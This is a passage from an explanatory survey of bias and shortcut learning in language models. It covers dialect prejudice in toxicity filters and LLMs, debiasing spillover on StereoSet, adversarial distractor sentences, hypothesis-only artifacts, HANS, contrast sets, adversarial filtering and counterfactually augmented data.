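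The filter did better in human ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the model's continuations fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for AAE prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned prompts. With only 100 samples per setting, the difference between the dialects is within the margin of error. Perspective still gave higher toxicity scores to continuations of AAE prompts. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective rated as very likely toxic to be non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Lowering the automatic score further might therefore remove more harmless text and little abuse.

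Loss can also miss serious damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter on a model's output accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−(1/n) × ln ε

A filter that rejected 99 of every 100 drafts about female actors would have ε = 0.01. The loss on a 100-token text would rise by at most 4.6/100 = 0.046 per token, which is easy to overlook, even though the model would almost never write about those actors. A small gap in loss between groups therefore does not rule out bias, although a large gap is evidence of it.

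### Prejudice without any mention of race

A model can also treat dialects unequally when it understands both. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a technique in which linguists play recordings of different dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. They gave texts in AAE or Standard American English (SAE) to 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and measured the probability each assigned to words such as "intelligent" as descriptions of the writer. The prompts never mentioned race. One setting used 2,019 AAE tweets and their SAE translations, pairing "they be feelin too real" with "they feel too real".

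The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with AAE included "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". On average they were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that American surveys had recorded since 1933. When the prompt named African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives.

The models' decisions also differed by dialect. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. When the defendant was said to have committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty over a life sentence in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases. They also matched AAE writers with less prestigious jobs. No court decides cases this way, so the figures show a tendency but do not predict real verdicts. Tests with Appalachian English and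 with misspelled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not account for the results.

Larger models processed AAE better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Training on human ratings, which turned GPT-3 into GPT-3.5, raised the favourability of openly expressed stereotypes from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2, but did not significantly change that of covert ones (−1.15 to −1.03). The researchers point out that common human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Feedback may even disadvantage AAE. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises research showing that reward models, which learn to score answers from human preferences, are on average about 4% less accurate on AAE texts.

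Newer models show the same prejudice, as well as some other social biases covered in a later section. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models rated AAE tweets worse when given each tweet alone, and the gap grew when they were given both versions side by side, as they might be when ranking job applicants. The gap did not grow consistently in other versions of Llama. Naming the dialect widened the gap, whereas naming a racial group, which is a different test, had made the models in Hofmann's study more positive. The three models in the 2026 paper date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

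### When a fix for one stereotype affects others

Bolukbasi's projection is still in use, now on the activations of language models. Two of the four techniques in the study by Chand and colleagues, introduced in the first section, rely on it. In that study, only about a fifth of the fixes significantly improved the score for the intended subject, and scores for other subjects often got worse. The techniques were:

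- Logit steering, which finds a direction v from contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and subtracts it from the activations h in the model's second-to-last layer: h′ = h − (h · v)v.
- Activation patching, which makes the same subtraction in the last five layers.
- BiasEdit, which trains small networks to change some of the model's weights until a stereotype and its opposite are equally probable.
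- Prompt debiasing, which adds an instruction to avoid stereotypes and some examples of neutral statements.

The test was StereoSet, a benchmark that gives three continuations for each short context. One context is "My neighbor is Hispanic." The stereotype is "He doesn't speak English", the anti-stereotype is "He went to college and is a teacher", and the unrelated continuation is "Dogs have funny tails." The language modelling score (LMS) reflects how often the model ranks a sensible continuation above the unrelated one. The stereotype score (SS) reflects how often it ranks the stereotype above the anti-stereotype. ICAT combines the two scores using the formula in the first section.

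Suppose that out of 100 entries a model favours a sensible continuation in 90 (an LMS of 90) and the stereotype in 60 (an SS of 60). Its ICAT is 90 × 40/50 = 72. A fix then brings SS down to the ideal 50 but also lowers LMS to 70, so ICAT falls to 70 × 50/50 = 70. The fix has made the model slightly worse as measured by ICAT, although it would count as a complete success on SS alone.

Only BiasEdit lowered SS for the intended subject in most of its runs (72.5%), and its training on StereoSet entries may have helped. Prompt debiasing did so in 45% of runs, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. A change with random effects would lower SS about half the time.

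Chand and colleagues attribute the spillover to overlapping concepts. Text about religion, for instance, often also concerns ethnicity and gender roles, so changing one disturbs the others. But some of the harm looks more like general damage. Techniques aimed at profession lowered ICAT for profession itself by an average of 3.16 points, and those aimed at race lowered ICAT by 1.70 points for race and 3.20 for profession. LMS fell in seven of the ten models. General damage cannot explain all of the harm, because many runs that reduced stereotyping on the intended subject increased SS on another.

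Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues argued in 2021 that tests like StereoSet reflect the norms of the time and place that produced them, in this case modern English-speaking cultures. Others have objected to StereoSet's spelling and grammar, and to entries whose "stereotypes" are harmless or ambiguous. In the example about the neighbour, the two sensible continuations differ in length and topic as well as in stereotype, so a model could prefer one for reasons unrelated to prejudice. The subjects also differ in size, so one entry changes SS by 1.3 points for religion but by only 0.1 for race, which has 976 entries. These faults make the exact percentages uncertain, but they do not explain why coherence fell.

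The models were small. Half had seven billion parameters, and the rest had between one and three billion. The smaller ones generally lost more coherence, so the far larger models of 2026 may lose less. Whether stereotypes would also spill over less is unknown. All four techniques act on a finished model, so the study's findings don't apply to fixes to the training data.

### Fixes that did less damage

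Some fixes have worked without measured harm. In Chand and colleagues' tests, BiasEdit produced the three largest reductions in stereotyping on an untargeted subject, and LMS also rose in two of those runs. They could not predict which runs would turn out this way.

Developers can correct the labels instead of altering the model. In a second experiment, Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. Workers given no further information answered "yes" for 42.5% of AAE tweets. A separate group, told the likely dialect and asked to consider it, answered "yes" for 33.1%. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have answered "no" simply to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the effect on false alarms and missed abuse remains untested. Developers can also collect more text from a neglected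 group, or use worst-group training, which puts more weight on the groups with the most errors.

To reduce dialect prejudice, Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the rating it had originally given the SAE version alone. This narrowed the gap on several traits, including sophistication, when the model rated tweets one at a time. Instructing the model to avoid bias also helped in most cases, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run. When the fine-tuned model compared the two versions side by side, the improvement was not consistent across traits.

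## From 2017: high test scores that rested on shortcuts

The toxicity classifiers in the previous section learned to associate dialect with abuse from the labels in their training data. From 2017, researchers found similar problems in tasks that were supposed to require understanding. The best programs scored close to humans on some of these tasks, but they got many of their right answers by using shortcuts.

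### A distracting sentence

SQuAD is a collection of 107,785 questions that people wrote about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a string of words from the paragraph. The usual score, F1, gives partial credit to an answer that shares words with the right one. In 2017 the best system scored 84.7 and people scored 91.2.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested whether such systems could tell a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it. In one example, the paragraph mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading system answered correctly at first, but changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" when Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the paragraph.

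They produced such sentences in four steps:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Take a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list, in this case "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
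4. Have crowd workers correct the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the real answer.

Jia and Liang had up to five sentences they could add for each question, and their main test used whichever one lowered the model's score most. Across 16 published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When one of the sentences was chosen at random, it fell to 46.6, while people's score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. In the four models they studied most closely, 96.6% of the new wrong answers came from the added sentence.

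They also tried to fix the problem by retraining one system on paragraphs with such sentences. This raised its score on the altered test from 34.8 to 70.4 and lowered its score on ordinary paragraphs by less than a point. But when they put the extra sentence at the beginning and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers.

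### Answers from one sentence alone

Much of the research on shortcuts uses a task called natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides how they are related. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false (contradiction). These examples come from the instructions for SNLI, a set of about 550,000 pairs. Crowd workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each caption. MNLI, mentioned in the first section, was made the same way from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other text, and is somewhat smaller but more varied.

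Natural language inference should be impossible without the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI it got about 53%, compared with about 35%.

The workers' habits made this possible. To write something that must be true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "guitar" with "instrument", or deleted words from the premise. For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. For a contradiction, they used "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the photograph were asleep. Cats were also common in contradictions, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged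 some of this, since their examples include "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best full model they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The score on the hard pairs was far above chance, so the model did use the premise, but the overall score overstated its ability to infer. Discarding the easy pairs would not have solved the problem. For example, if developers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would become a clue for neutral and entailed pairs instead.

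Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. A model that saw only the hypothesis significantly beat the most common label on six of them. For each word w and label l they computed

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

In SNLI, 88% of the 108 examined hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, as were all 52 containing "Nobody". Another dataset had no words that strongly predicted the label, but many of its non-entailed hypotheses were ungrammatical because a program had swapped one word for another, and the model seemed to pick up on the bad grammar.

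A high hypothesis-only score does not always come from artifacts, though. One dataset includes hypotheses such as "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can reject without a premise. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6% on this dataset, better than any published system that read both sentences. Some of that score reflects knowledge about the world, even if the dataset was meant to test something else.

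Hypothesis-only tests have since become a common check on new data. Inference examples written by language models also contain clues to the label, according to *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024). Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on those of other models than on SNLI, which suggests different models produce similar clues. A baseline given only one sentence still reached 61.6% in a 2025 inference study that the next section covers.

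### HANS: a test against word overlap

Other shortcuts involve both sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models assume entailment whenever the words of the hypothesis also appear in the premise. They tested three versions of this rule. For each version, the table shows a pair on which it fails, how many MNLI training pairs support or contradict it, and how often the pretrained model BERT was right on pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

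| Rule: the premise implies ... | Premise and false conclusion | MNLI pairs for / against | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 / 261 | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 / 72 | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 / 58 | 16% |

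The challenge set, called HANS, has 30,000 pairs that a program generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, where BERT scored 84%. All four were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where the rules were right. Where the rules were wrong, the three models other than BERT scored between 1% and 11%, although random guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair wrong that was like "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

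Crowd workers also scored lower on HANS than on MNLI, averaging 76% compared with 92% in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the crowd workers did equally well on both halves of HANS, so they were probably not using the same rules as the models.

The training data seemed to be the main cause. Other research had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, but training on MNLI did little to encourage this, because pairs supporting the overlap rule outnumbered the exceptions by more than eight to one. About half of the exceptions had a negation only in the premise ("I don't care" → "I care"), so a model could handle them with a second shortcut based on negation and keep the first.

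When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-style pairs to the training data, BERT scored 100% on the test, and its MNLI score did not drop. The two weakest models lost 3 and 6 points on MNLI. To see whether BERT had merely memorised the templates, they left some out of the added data, and BERT still handled several of those well. But when the added data contained passive sentences only as examples of non-entailment, BERT began to label valid conclusions from passives as non-entailment too. Its accuracy on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" → "The tourists supported the authors" fell from 100% to 0%.

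Besides overlap and giveaway words, models can use position and style as clues, according to the survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022). For instance, if the answer is always in the same sentence position in the training passages, a question-answering model may learn to look only there.

### Contrast sets and CheckList

HANS tests for a shortcut that its makers already suspected. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a method that works without knowing the shortcut. Experts take an ordinary test example and make small edits that change the right answer. The edits leave most telltale words and habits of style in place, so a model that relies on them will tend to give the same answer as before.

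One example is about the order of two events. Colonel Collins followed a normal career "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", so the selection came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent only if it gets every example in the set right. A model that gets 90% of examples right, with independent errors, would be consistent on only about 66% (0.9⁴) of sets of four.

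The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. In many cases, one person could produce about 1,000 examples in a week. The researchers avoided choosing edits that fooled a particular model, because the results would reflect that model's quirks.

CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), borrows from software testing. The tester lists abilities that a system should have, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. In a sentiment classifier they might look like this:

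- Minimum functionality test: simple sentences with a known answer. "The food was not good" should be negative.
- Invariance test: a change that should not matter. Replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a tweet about a flight should leave the answer alone.
- Directional expectation test: a change that should push the score one way or not at all. Adding "I will never fly with you again" to a complaint should not make the score more positive.

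Templates can turn each test into hundreds of cases. He, whose talk the first section introduced, cites results for Google's commercial sentiment service, which failed 76.4% of cases in a test of negation and 20.8% in a test that changed names. These rates don't show how often the service fails on ordinary sentences, because the cases were designed to expose errors.

### What a challenge set can show

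A low score on a challenge set is evidence of a problem but does not always reveal its cause. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, so a model might fail because it uses the overlap rule or because it has not learned the construction. On non-entailed pairs with high overlap, a BERT model scored 12.9% on HANS and 82.5% on pairs taken from MNLI itself. The larger and better-trained RoBERTa scored 56.2% and 93.6%. The overlap rule alone cannot explain such a difference. However, a model may do well on the MNLI pairs partly because many of the non-entailed ones contain a negation, which offers another shortcut. HANS probably exaggerates how much the overlap rule hurts on ordinary text, and the MNLI pairs may understate it.

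Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". A low score can show that a model has the wrong rule, but a high score cannot show that it has the right one, because nobody can write every possible edit. For example, the reading system that Jia and Liang retrained passed the test it had been trained for but failed a slight variation.

Tan, Joty and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reliability Testing for Natural Language Processing Systems* that most challenge sets and CheckList tests overestimate a system's worst-case performance, because people write the examples and cannot predict which inputs a large model will handle worst. Jia and Liang's results support this. The four models they tested most thoroughly averaged 75.7 on normal paragraphs, 43 when a randomly chosen distracting sentence was added, and 31.3 with the most harmful of up to five such sentences.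 When a program searched for the most harmful string of ten words, without regard to grammar, the average fell to 6.7. People writing tests would be unlikely to come up with such strings, although users would also be unlikely to type them.

Tan and colleagues therefore suggest searching for the worst case within one realistic kind of variation at a time, such as spelling or dialect. Suppose a review has five plausible spellings and a classifier gets four of them right. Its average-case score for that review is 80%, but its worst-case score is zero. Reporting both gives a better idea of the risk to users whose spelling differs from the training data. Somebody also has to decide which variations are realistic, and Tan and colleagues want experts and representatives of the affected users to take part.

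Results like these also go out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Bowman warned researchers against citing failures in old models as if they applied to current ones. One of his examples was Jia and Liang's experiment, which papers kept citing after newer models had recovered much of the lost accuracy. Bowman argued that underestimating systems is harmful too, because it leaves people unprepared for what the systems can do. Scores on HANS also rose quickly in results He presented, from 49.1% for a model without large-scale pretraining to 62.5% for BERT and 77.1% for a large RoBERTa.

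Some weaknesses remained. PAWS tests whether a model can recognise that two sentences with the same words mean different things, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" BERT scored 36.1% and the large RoBERTa 39.5%. All of these models are now old, and a later section covers such errors in newer ones.

### Is every single-word clue spurious?

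Poliak and colleagues listed giveaway words but set no threshold for how skewed a word must be. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues proposed one in *Competency Problems* (2021). They call a task a competency problem if no single word should reveal anything about the label by itself. With three labels, each word should then appear with each label a third of the time. The test compares the observed share p̂ with the expected share p₀ over n occurrences of the word:

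z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Suppose a word occurs in 900 examples and 450 of them are contradictions. Then p̂ = 0.5 and p₀ = 1/3. The denominator is √(⅓ × ⅔ / 900) ≈ 0.0157, so

z ≈ (0.5 − 0.333) / 0.0157 ≈ 10.6

A value above 2 is unusual for any one word, but in a dataset with many words, some will exceed 2 by chance. Testing 30,000 words with only a 1% risk of any false alarm requires a threshold of about 5. The example is far above that, and so is "sleeping" in SNLI, with a z of about 12.

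The statistic depends heavily on how often a word occurs, so in a large enough dataset even tiny skews become statistically significant. A word with 90,000 occurrences, 35% of them contradictions, also has a z of 10.6, although its presence would hardly help predict the label.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue that understanding language is a competency problem, so every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This includes "terrible" in a film review, which the first section treated as real evidence of a negative opinion. They reason that context can always change what a word contributes. A reviewer can write "not terrible" or "I expected it to be terrible", and a system that understands the sentence should not need to rely on that word alone.

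Eisenstein disagreed in *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), using a toy grammar to show that a word's correlation with the label can differ from its influence on the label. A word may correlate with the label although changing it would not change the label, as with "Titanic" in the first section. A word can also influence the label without correlating with it. Take a collection with equal numbers of four reviews: "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad". Each of the three words appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so every z is 0, yet adding or removing "not" always reverses the label. If "not good" becomes more common than "not bad", "not" starts to correlate with negative reviews, although its role in the language has not changed.

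Eisenstein concluded that nearly every word in real data will correlate with some label, and that people need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are dangerous. Both sides agree that a model should not judge a sentence by one word, but Gardner, Merrill and colleagues treat any word with a significant z as an artifact, whereas Eisenstein treats it only as a candidate. Eisenstein's position seems more useful to a developer with thousands of such words and time to investigate only a few, although the statistic is still a quick way to find candidates.

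### Testing whether a model uses a clue

UNMASK, a 2026 method by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates much of that investigation. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any example. On MNLI, it proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the system repaired faulty code and merged duplicates. The system tested these for correlation with a label on one part of the data, repeated the test on another part, and kept the ten highest-scoring patterns.

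The next step is the rewriting test described in the first section, with a second language model checking the rewrites. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the right answer. Removing the overlap of more than two words between premise and hypothesis lowered BERT's and RoBERTa's confidence in "entailment" by about 15 percentage points on average. Removing negation words from the hypothesis lowered their confidence in "contradiction" by about 8. (The odds ratio of 2.86 that the first section gave for "never" belongs, in the paper's detailed results, to a list of 21 negation words.)

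In the strongest correlation, the odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the premise contained a word such as "always" and the hypothesis one such as "never". The test did not show that either model relied on this pattern, which occurs in only about 1% of contradictions.

The sentiment results support Eisenstein in the dispute over single words, though they come from one model and one training run. Words such as "stupid" and "superb" had odds ratios of around 5, and a purely statistical test would flag them. But when the rewrites replaced them and kept the opinion, the classifier's confidence changed by less than one percentage point on average. The classifier evidently responded to the opinion and did not depend on those particular words. UNMASK cannot find a shortcut that nobody can express as a simple rule about the text, such as a general writing style, and a rewrite may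 change more than the intended pattern.

*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) also shows why such a test is useful. Haroon trained the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa to detect fake news in Urdu, using a collection in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. The model was 93% accurate on held-out articles from the same collection. On a second collection, where both kinds averaged 160 to 170 words, it classified 99.7% of the articles as fake and was right half the time. A model trained on the second collection was 77% accurate on the first.

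Haroon concludes that the first model had learned to treat long articles as fake. That is plausible, but the collections also differ in topic, with more politics in the first and more cricket and film in the second. Cutting every article in the first collection to at most 50 words, for both training and testing, lowered accuracy by less than a point. This doesn't rule out length as the cause, because many real articles were already shorter than 50 words, and the model could still use that to tell real from fake. A more direct test would be to shorten or pad the same article and check whether the model's answer changes.

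In English, one model may have learned a different clue, whether an article came from Reuters. All the real news in its training collection came from Reuters, and the model scored 100% on held-out articles but 50% on a collection with more varied sources.

Haroon also suspects that models use length to detect sarcasm, but the evidence for this is weaker. Sarcastic posts in a collection from debate forums averaged 42 words and the others 56, so a model could have used length to tell them apart. A model trained on those posts was still 64% accurate on tweets, compared with 79% on other forum posts. Ironic and ordinary tweets had almost the same average length, about 14 words, so a model trained on the tweets could have learned little from length. The paper reports both that this second model's performance collapsed on forum posts and that a technical error prevented the test, so the test cannot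 settle whether models rely on length.

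## From 2018: removing shortcuts by changing the data

If a model learns a shortcut from its training examples, developers can delete the examples that the shortcut solves or add new ones on which it fails. The resulting data can have flaws of its own.

### Adversarial filtering

Adversarial filtering uses one model to find easy examples and then removes or replaces them, so nobody has to know what the shortcut is. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced the method to build 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. One question begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the right ending is "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The right endings mostly came from real captions. A language model wrote 1,023 wrong ones for each question, and the filter chose among them:

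1. Give each question nine of the machine-written endings.
2. Split the questions at random into 80% and 20%. On the larger part, train a classifier to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the smaller part, find the wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one. Replace two of them per question with unused endings that it scores higher.
4. Repeat with a new split until the classifier stops getting worse.

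The classifier combined four simple models that looked at style, such as length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and wrong endings that seemed too plausible. On the resulting questions, people answered 88% correctly and the best models answered under 60% correctly. BERT soon reached 86%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT did it. Given only the four endings, without the context, BERT still scored 74.8%. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%. Guessing would give 25%. BERT had apparently learned to recognise machine-written text. Rerunning the filter with BERT as the classifier did not solve this, because the old language model's endings were too easy to spot, and BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. With endings from the newer model GPT, it fell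 below 30%. The researchers used GPT and BERT to build a new set of 70,000 questions, HellaSwag, on which people scored 95.6% and the best model 47.3%.

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a cheaper version called AFLite, which deletes examples from an existing dataset and needs no generated endings. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe how it works:

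1. Fine-tune a strong model on a small part of the data, then discard that part. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each example i a predictability score, p(i) = correct predictions for i / all predictions for i.
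4. Delete the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
5. Repeat until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

If 19 of the 20 classifiers tested on an example get it right, its score is 0.95 and AFLite will probably remove it. Le Bras and colleagues ran AFLite on SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs from the previous section, using RoBERTa as the strong model. With a strict setting, they kept 92,000 of the 550,000 training pairs and filtered the test pairs in the same way.

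| Accuracy on SNLI | All pairs | Random 92,000 | Filtered 92,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The random sample shows that the smaller amount of data explains little of the drop. After filtering, a model given only the hypothesis could still predict some answers, since it scored above the roughly 33% expected from guessing.

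Training on the 182,000 pairs kept by a milder filter setting also helped on some outside tests. On the HANS pairs where the word-overlap rules give the wrong answer, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 88% to 94% for the first rule in the previous section's table, from 28% to 46% for the second and from 22% to 39% for the third, though the last figure varied a lot between runs. On seven other kinds of test, the filtered data changed scores by less than three points in either direction.

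### Hard for whom?

A filter keeps the examples that were hard for one particular model. Suppose models A and B each get 90% of 1,000 test examples right, and their errors are unrelated. Deleting every example that A gets right leaves 100. A now scores 0% and B still scores about 90%, although the two are equally good.

Real filters are less extreme, but Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found the same effect. They filtered the test examples of four datasets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the filter, and then tested all 18 on the remaining examples. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after the strongest filter. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when tested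 on examples it had filtered itself, and none rose.

The rest of the ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Some of this is probably noise, because when all the models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one of them up several places. On the two datasets of commonsense questions, where scores stayed further above chance, the stronger models still tended to score higher. HellaSwag fits this pattern, since BERT-Large was the filter and still got the best score. It was also the strongest model in that comparison, so the filter may have lowered its score but still left it in first place.

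Filtering also tends to keep examples with questionable labels. Five people had labelled each test pair in MNLI and SNLI, and the pairs that remained after the stronger filters were those on which they agreed least. Such pairs may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the lower human score on filtered SNLI is consistent with all three. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model to measure how hard a dataset is.

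### Editing examples to reverse the answer

A counterfactual example is a minimally edited copy of an example with a different correct answer. The contrast sets in the previous section use such edits to test models. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used them for training. They paid crowd workers 65 cents per edit to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker turned

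"'Election' is a highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating thriller-drama"

into

"'Election' is a highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing 'thriller-drama'".

This should work because workers leave irrelevant words alone. In the original reviews, "horror" tended to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. After editing, each word appears about equally often in positive and negative reviews, so it no longer helps to predict the label.

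The table compares 1,707 reviews plus their edited versions with the same total number of unedited reviews. The linear model is a simple classifier that gives each word a weight.

| Model and training data | Original reviews | Edited reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, unedited | 85.1% | 54.3% | 74.7% | 61.2% | 81.8% |
| Linear, with edits | 83.7% | 87.3% | 77.1% | 66.5% | 87.6% |
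| BERT, unedited | 90.2% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| BERT, with edits | 88.5% | 95.1% | 85.1% | 82.9% | 89.4% |

Training on the edited reviews lowered both models' scores on ordinary film reviews by a point or two. The large gains on edited reviews came partly from training on similar edits, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp are better evidence, since nobody had edited those texts.

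The results for natural language inference were less clear. Workers made four edited versions of each of about 1,670 SNLI pairs, two with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis. BERT trained on the original and edited pairs, about 8,300 in total, scored 67.1% on edited test pairs, compared with 55.4% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On ordinary test pairs, it scored 73.5% after the first kind of training and 77.8% after the second.

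Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, then trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 pairs and tested it on MNLI, whose text comes from other sources. It did better than when they trained it on the 1,700 unedited pairs alone, but no better than when they trained it on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edited pairs probably had no advantage because edited copies repeat most of the original words. The edited set had only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as an ordinary set of the same size.

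RoBERTa did worse on one test after training with the edits than after training on the 1,700 unedited pairs alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the right answer.

### Why edits can backfire

Joshi and He (2021) offered an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, which a small example from He's 2022 talk illustrates. The training data starts with two reviews, "The book is good" (positive) and "The movie is boring" (negative). A simple classifier that counts how often each word occurs with each label gives "book" and "good" a weight of +1, and "movie" and "boring" a weight of −1. After two edited reviews are added, "The book is not good" (negative) and "The movie is fascinating" (positive), "book", "movie" and "good" each occur once with each label, so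 their weights fall to 0. This was intended for "book" and "movie", but not for "good". The classifier is left with only "boring", "fascinating" and "not", so it can no longer tell that "The film is good" is positive.

An edit marks the words it changes as important and everything else as irrelevant, so if workers always make the same kind of change, the model learns to ignore useful evidence they never touched. Joshi and He proved that in a simple linear model, editing too few of the useful features can lead to a larger error than no editing.

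They also tested this on real edits, which they sorted into types such as inserting words, replacing single words and changing a negation. RoBERTa trained only on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions, while a model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs scored 74.9%. On edits that changed a negation, the model trained on insertions scored 55.0% and the one trained on ordinary pairs scored 69.3%. When they mixed more types of edit into a training set of fixed size, accuracy on MNLI rose. Collecting more edits of the usual kinds helped much less, and beyond about 2,000 examples ordinary data was better.

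The edits had also strengthened old shortcuts. Among pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, 52% were contradictions before editing and 66% afterwards, presumably because adding "not" is the easiest way to make a sentence false. Among pairs with high word overlap, the share of entailments rose from 66% to 77%. On MNLI pairs that contained a negation but were not contradictions, a model trained with the edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for one trained on ordinary pairs.

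This may also explain why the method worked better for reviews. Reversing a film review means changing several of its many opinion words in different ways, while changing one word is often enough for a short photo caption.

### Writing examples to fool a model

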